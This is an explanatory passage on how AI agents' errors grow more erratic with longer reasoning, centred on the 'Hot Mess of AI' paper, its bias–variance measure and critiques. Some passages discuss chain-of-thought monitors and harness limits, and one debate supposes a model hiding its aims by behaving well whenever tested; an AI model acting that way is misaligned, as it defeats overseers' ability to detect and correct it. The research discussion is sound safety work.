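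Some differences don't appear in the text. In Jaca and colleagues' experiment, the internal states of two runs differed while their texts were still identical. Farid cites 2026 research in which signs of a repetition loop appeared in a model's internal states before the loop was visible in its output. Someone with access to those states could notice these signs sooner than someone reading the text, but users of commercial models usually can't see even the raw chain of reasoning.

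Long chains also need automated readers, which miss some errors. Von Recum and colleagues tested how well models could find the first wrong step in reasoning. OpenAI's o3 found it 92% of the time in tasks that involved tracking objects as people swapped them, but only 64% of the time in tasks that involved sorting words alphabetically. The older GPT-4 found it 62% and 35% of the time, respectively. These were mistakes in short tasks, so the figures don't show how well a current monitor would spot an agent planning something harmful.

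Limits on what the agent can do work even if its overseer misreads its reasoning. A harness can give the coding agent a copy of the project, block access to the live login server, and require a person's approval before any change reaches customers. The agent then can't lock anyone out without that approval, however strange its chain of thought becomes. The overseer needs to know which actions are possible but doesn't have to predict which one the agent will choose. But these limits also block useful actions. If the bug occurs only on the live server, an agent confined to a copy may never find it, no matter how long it reasons.

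## Measuring how erratic errors become as reasoning lengthens

Suppose the coding agent tries to fix the login bug and fails. If it starts again from the same files, it may make the same wrong edit or a different one. Testing will reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, but rerunning the agent won't fix it. An erratic mistake may disappear on the next attempt and return later, when nobody is checking. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of models' error is erratic in this sense, and whether that share grows as they reason for longer.

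The title refers to a blog post by one of the paper's authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Many arguments about AI risk assume that a very capable system with a wrong goal would pursue it consistently. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that such a system might instead be a "hot mess", as people often are, and take actions that undermine one another.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Run an agent many times on one unit test, which is a small automatic check of a piece of code. Score each run 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the share of runs that pass. Then

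error = average of (1 − score)² = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − average score)² = (1 − p)²

variance = average of (score − average score)² = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to the first. Bias is how far the agent's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the runs differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

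| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so the most reliable of these agents gets the highest score. An agent that never fails gets no score because it has no error to divide up. The measure describes the make-up of the error, not its size.

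For several tests, the score is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent tried that test again. Suppose one agent always fails the same two tests out of ten and always passes the rest, while another fails each of the ten in 20% of runs. Both fail 20% of the time, but the first scores 0 because retrying a failed test never helps, while the second scores 0.8 because a retry passes 80% of the time.

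The comparison is less informative when agents fail at different rates. An agent that always fails test A and fails test B half the time scores 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. If its developers fix the failures on A, its score rises to 0.5, even though it handles B as before.

### How the experiments worked

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (many academic subjects), and the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also used questions about AI risk from the collection that Gema's earlier study drew on for its questions about being switched off.

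The models answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they usually gave three answers with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt. On SWE-bench, each model attempted all 500 tasks 30 times, with limits of an hour and 250 messages per attempt. A check with 100 answers per question showed that the overall figures stabilized after around 30 answers per question, though the figures for a single question might not.

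The SWE-bench results use squared error, as in the example above. A multiple-choice question can have several wrong answers, so the main results there use a different formula. The researchers had the larger models give a probability for each option, and the error was the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. It splits as

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

where y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over all runs (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Squared error gave similar patterns.

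### Longer reasoning, more erratic errors

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length on every kind of test. On SWE-bench, it rose whether they measured length in actions, reasoning tokens or total output. On GPQA, models were also less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. Bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster.

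A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but those mistakes aren't necessarily more erratic. In the unit-test example, an agent that fails more often scores lower, yet it could easily give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time.

Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys could explain part of the trend. The calculation assumes the key is right, so when the key is wrong and a model gives the true answer every time, that counts as pure bias. Such cases could make up much of the remaining error on easy questions, which would lower error-incoherence there even if reasoning had no effect.

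The researchers also asked some of the AI-risk questions without answer options. These open-ended versions have no fixed right answer, so the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the replies spread. The spread generally grew with reasoning length. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost from one sample to the next, though they picked this example because it was among the most variable.

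Harder questions tend to take longer, so difficulty could still explain the trend. To control for it, the researchers divided the runs on each GPQA question into those shorter and those longer than the median for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided runs by the number of actions. (A SWE-bench run that hit a limit counted as having changed nothing, so the cap itself may have caused some of the failures among the longest runs.)

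### Mixed results on model size

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the MMLU questions that took the least reasoning and higher error-incoherence on those that took the most. Size reduced bias at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but it reduced variance much more slowly on hard ones. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

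*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) traced the rise to the formula. When each answer is a single letter, the geometric mean puts almost all its probability on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and the whole error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000, higher than the 0.940 for a model that divides its answers equally among three options. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

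Larger models have fewer questions that they always get wrong, which raises their score even if their answers become steadier. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, including on the hardest questions. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions.

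Graham and colleagues didn't re-measure the trend with reasoning length, and their objection is weaker there because variance itself rose with length, not just its share of the error, and the shorter and longer runs being compared had similar accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of size by training tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a function. The function here was bowl-shaped and four-dimensional. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

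That conclusion depends on an unusual kind of variance. The models always output their most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points instead of repeated runs. If the starting points are spread evenly around the lowest point, a model that always stops halfway to it will have almost no bias, because its final positions average out to that point. Nearly all its error will count as variance, even though it consistently stops short.

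*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein called the relationship complex but said that two of three settings showed a clear rise. Those two are the optimizer experiment and a survey from his 2023 post. In the survey, one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The survey measures opinions, and neither setting shows how the answers of actual language models vary.

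### Why a long run may be a symptom of trouble

A time limit shortens reasoning, so it matters whether length causes the erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA using the companies' own settings. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. For most models, raising the budget made errors slightly less erratic, even though runs that happened to be long were much more erratic.

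Raising the budget did not make errors more erratic, which suggests that length itself is not the problem. As with the logic puzzles in Gema's earlier study, confusion probably both lengthens a run and makes its answer less predictable. A model may misread the question, reach two conflicting results or abandon one method for another. If so, stopping the run earlier would not resolve the confusion.

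Suppose a harness stops every run at the median length. The shorter runs are unaffected, but the longer ones have to answer from an unfinished chain that still contains whatever made it long. Even if the cap turned every long run into a typical short one, accuracy would hardly change, because short and long runs were about equally accurate. The cap would save tokens, but these results give no reason to expect it to make errors more consistent. Testing that would require cutting off some runs at random and comparing the spread of their answers with that of uninterrupted runs, which Hägele and colleagues didn't do.

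The researchers suspect that larger budgets give models more chance to backtrack and correct errors, but the companies don't publish how their budget settings work. Qwen3's chains are public, so they counted how often "wait" appeared in them. On GPQA, the frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were more erratic when "wait" appeared more often, which could mean the models were reviewing their work too cautiously.

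When a run goes far past the normal length for its task, a harness could still treat that as a warning and tell the agent to run the tests or ask the user a question. Abandoning the run is riskier, because a harness that discarded long runs on hard problems would lose many of the right answers. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of hard logic problems in Chinese, compared reasoning lengths for right and wrong answers. On its hardest third, Claude Opus 5's median reasoning length was 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. For four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong answers took more reasoning than right ones on the easiest problems, but right answers took more on the rest.

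### Averaging several runs

Erratic errors partly cancel out when several answers are combined. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Measured by squared error, bias stayed the same, while variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. If B is the squared bias of a single run, V is its variance and E is the number of runs averaged, then

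error-incoherence = (V/E) / (B + V/E) = V / (V + E · B)

If B and V are both 0.1, averaging four runs lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2 and the total error from 0.2 to 0.125. No number of runs will bring the error below 0.1, because averaging doesn't affect bias.

An agent can't average two file edits or two payments, but it can reason several times and take the action that most runs choose. If each run picks the right action 90% of the time, a majority of five independent runs picks it about 99% of the time. If each run picks the right action only 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, voting lowers the success rate to about 32%. Either way, the agent has to run five chains of reasoning and wait for the slowest, unless the harness stops once three agree.

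Voting works only before the agent acts because, as Hägele and colleagues note, the state of the world usually can't be reset between attempts. The coding agent could write five fixes in five copies of the project and test them all. But if one run deletes customer accounts on the live server, the other four can't restore them by outvoting it.

### Disputes over what the results mean

Most of the criticism concerns the word "incoherent". In its original conference abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* stated that models themselves become more incoherent as they reason and act for longer. Readers could easily take this to mean that the models contradict themselves or lose track of their goals. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has an incoherence score close to 1 even though it's almost always right.

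The researchers accepted much of this. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and they agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They later adopted the term "error-incoherence" and changed the text to refer to models' errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for how hastily they had written the accompanying blog post but defended the paper and called the link with task length "extremely robust".

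There is still disagreement about what the results imply for more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They add that models trained to pursue a badly chosen goal could still do so consistently. RobertM objects that the paper assumes models don't hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a model hiding its aims would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That holds only if the unwanted outcome appears during the test, so a model that behaved well whenever it was being tested would show no bias.

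Another objection applies even to runs on the same question. A LessWrong critic argued that there may be short plausible arguments for only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made for any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was reasoning. Hägele and colleagues don't appear to have replied. If the critic is right, longer runs are still harder to predict, but the variety of their answers is weak evidence about the models.

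Error-incoherence may also combine several kinds of failure. Another LessWrong post distinguishes three:

- The agent reads something important early on but no longer uses it when it acts.
- The agent never looks for information that a single tool call or question would have supplied.
- The agent has all the relevant information and still makes a bad choice, because its values are wrong for that situation.

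To separate the three kinds of failure, the post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision, which should prevent the first kind, and prompting the agent to gather more information, which should prevent the second. Any failures that remain belong to the third. The post predicts that lost information mostly explains why errors become more erratic as reasoning lengthens, but doesn't test this. A failure to use tools can't explain the pattern on GPQA, where the models had no tools. It might explain the pattern on SWE-bench, and there acting earlier would help more than reasoning further.

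### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of shorter and longer runs on models from late 2026. *Latent Coherence* (2026) is the closest test. It checked whether each of seven frontier models gave probability estimates that were consistent with one another. For each model, the wording that led to more reasoning did not change how consistent the estimates were. This differs from consistency across runs, since a model can give the same inconsistent estimates every time.

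Graham and colleagues asked 16 models each of 175 questions 20 times, such as whether it's fine to drive after four beers. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, because even a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or it has no preference. Either could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching on the question about being disconnected. For every model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, all 20 answers were compatible on most questions (71% to 94%, depending on the model). But reasoning was off or set to low for all of them, so the test provides little evidence about long chains.

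Agents vary more when they carry out whole tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that agents' scores changed on anywhere from 18% of them, for a GPT Sol model, to 46%, for a Claude Sonnet model. The changes almost cancelled out, so they would be easy to miss in the average score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 web research and customer service tasks. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. Consistency was low even for recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On harder web research tasks, the time, tokens and money that most models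 used also varied more between runs, so a limit that is enough for one run may cut off the next.
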